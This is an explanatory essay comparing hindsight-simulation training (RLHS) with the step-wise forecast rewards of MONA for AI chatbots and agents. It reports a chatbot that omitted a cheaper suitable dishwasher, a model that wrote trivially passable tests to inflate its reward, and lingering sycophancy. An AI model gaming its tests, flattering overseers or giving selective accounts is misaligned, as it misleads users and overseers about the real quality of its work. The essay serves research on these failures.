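A good outcome can follow bad advice. Suppose one piece of advice works for 90% of users and another for 80%. If a judge compares one outcome of each, the better advice looks better 18% of the time, the worse advice looks better 8% of the time, and the rest are ties. The judge therefore prefers the worse advice in 31% of the comparisons that aren't ties. A real user experiences only one outcome, but a simulation can repeat the same situation. Averaging 100 accurate simulated outcomes for each piece of advice would rank the better one first about 97% of the time.

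The outcome also depends on what the user does. If the chatbot truthfully says that no television has 8K and the customer buys one anyway, the honest answer gets a low score. Training on outcomes penalizes a false claim only when the customer acts on it instead of checking the label, so simulated customers have to be about as trusting as real ones.

A judge usually sees only the result of the option the user chose. *RLHS* reports a failure in which two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer needed, one at $770 and one at $950, and the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and it met the requirement, so partial hindsight did not reveal that the customer could have saved $180. It is even harder to detect when a chatbot wrongly says that nothing is suitable, because a customer who buys nothing gets no further information.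 Liang and colleagues also tested full hindsight, which reveals all the options, and found that it aligned satisfaction with utility. Full hindsight is possible in a simulator but rarely available in real life.

Long horizons are harder still. Liang and colleagues bound the error from judging after $N$ steps instead of waiting for every consequence. If the reward at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and each further step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, the estimated difference between two policies is wrong by at most

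$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, a user can gain at most 10 in total. An immediate judgment can be wrong by up to 9, and a judgment after 50 steps by up to 0.05. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the possible total is 100, and the error after 50 steps can still be 60. The bound also assumes that the observed steps are accurate, which becomes less likely as a simulation gets longer. Simulating whether a television has 8K takes one step, but the effects of advice to leave a job or a marriage take years, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture them.

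Developers could instead wait for real outcomes. An earlier version of *RLHS* gave a theoretical argument for simply delaying human feedback. But waiting makes feedback rarer as well as later. Suppose 1% of customers rate the advice immediately and a tenth of those answer another question a week later. Collecting 10,000 delayed judgments then takes 10 million conversations instead of 1 million, and the model being judged may no longer be in use by the time they arrive. A small number of real delayed judgments could be more useful for checking a simulator than for training the assistant directly.

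Some researchers would rather keep outcomes out of training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry that agents that take several steps can interfere with how people measure the result. In one of their experiments, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, so it got a high measured reward for poor code. Their method rewards each step separately, using an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be rather than its actual consequences. The model trained this way got a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Gaming of the reward could return when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes.

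This is nearly the opposite of hindsight simulation, but the two methods address different kinds of influence. A shopping chatbot can distort a customer's forecast but can't change the resolution of a television, so judging the outcome is safer. An agent that writes its own tests or handles the customer's complaints can also distort the outcome, so relying on a forecast by someone who understands its plan may be safer. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can't eliminate sycophancy, because a single answer can still win approval by telling the overseer what they want to hear. They don't recommend it for present systems, since it may also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand.
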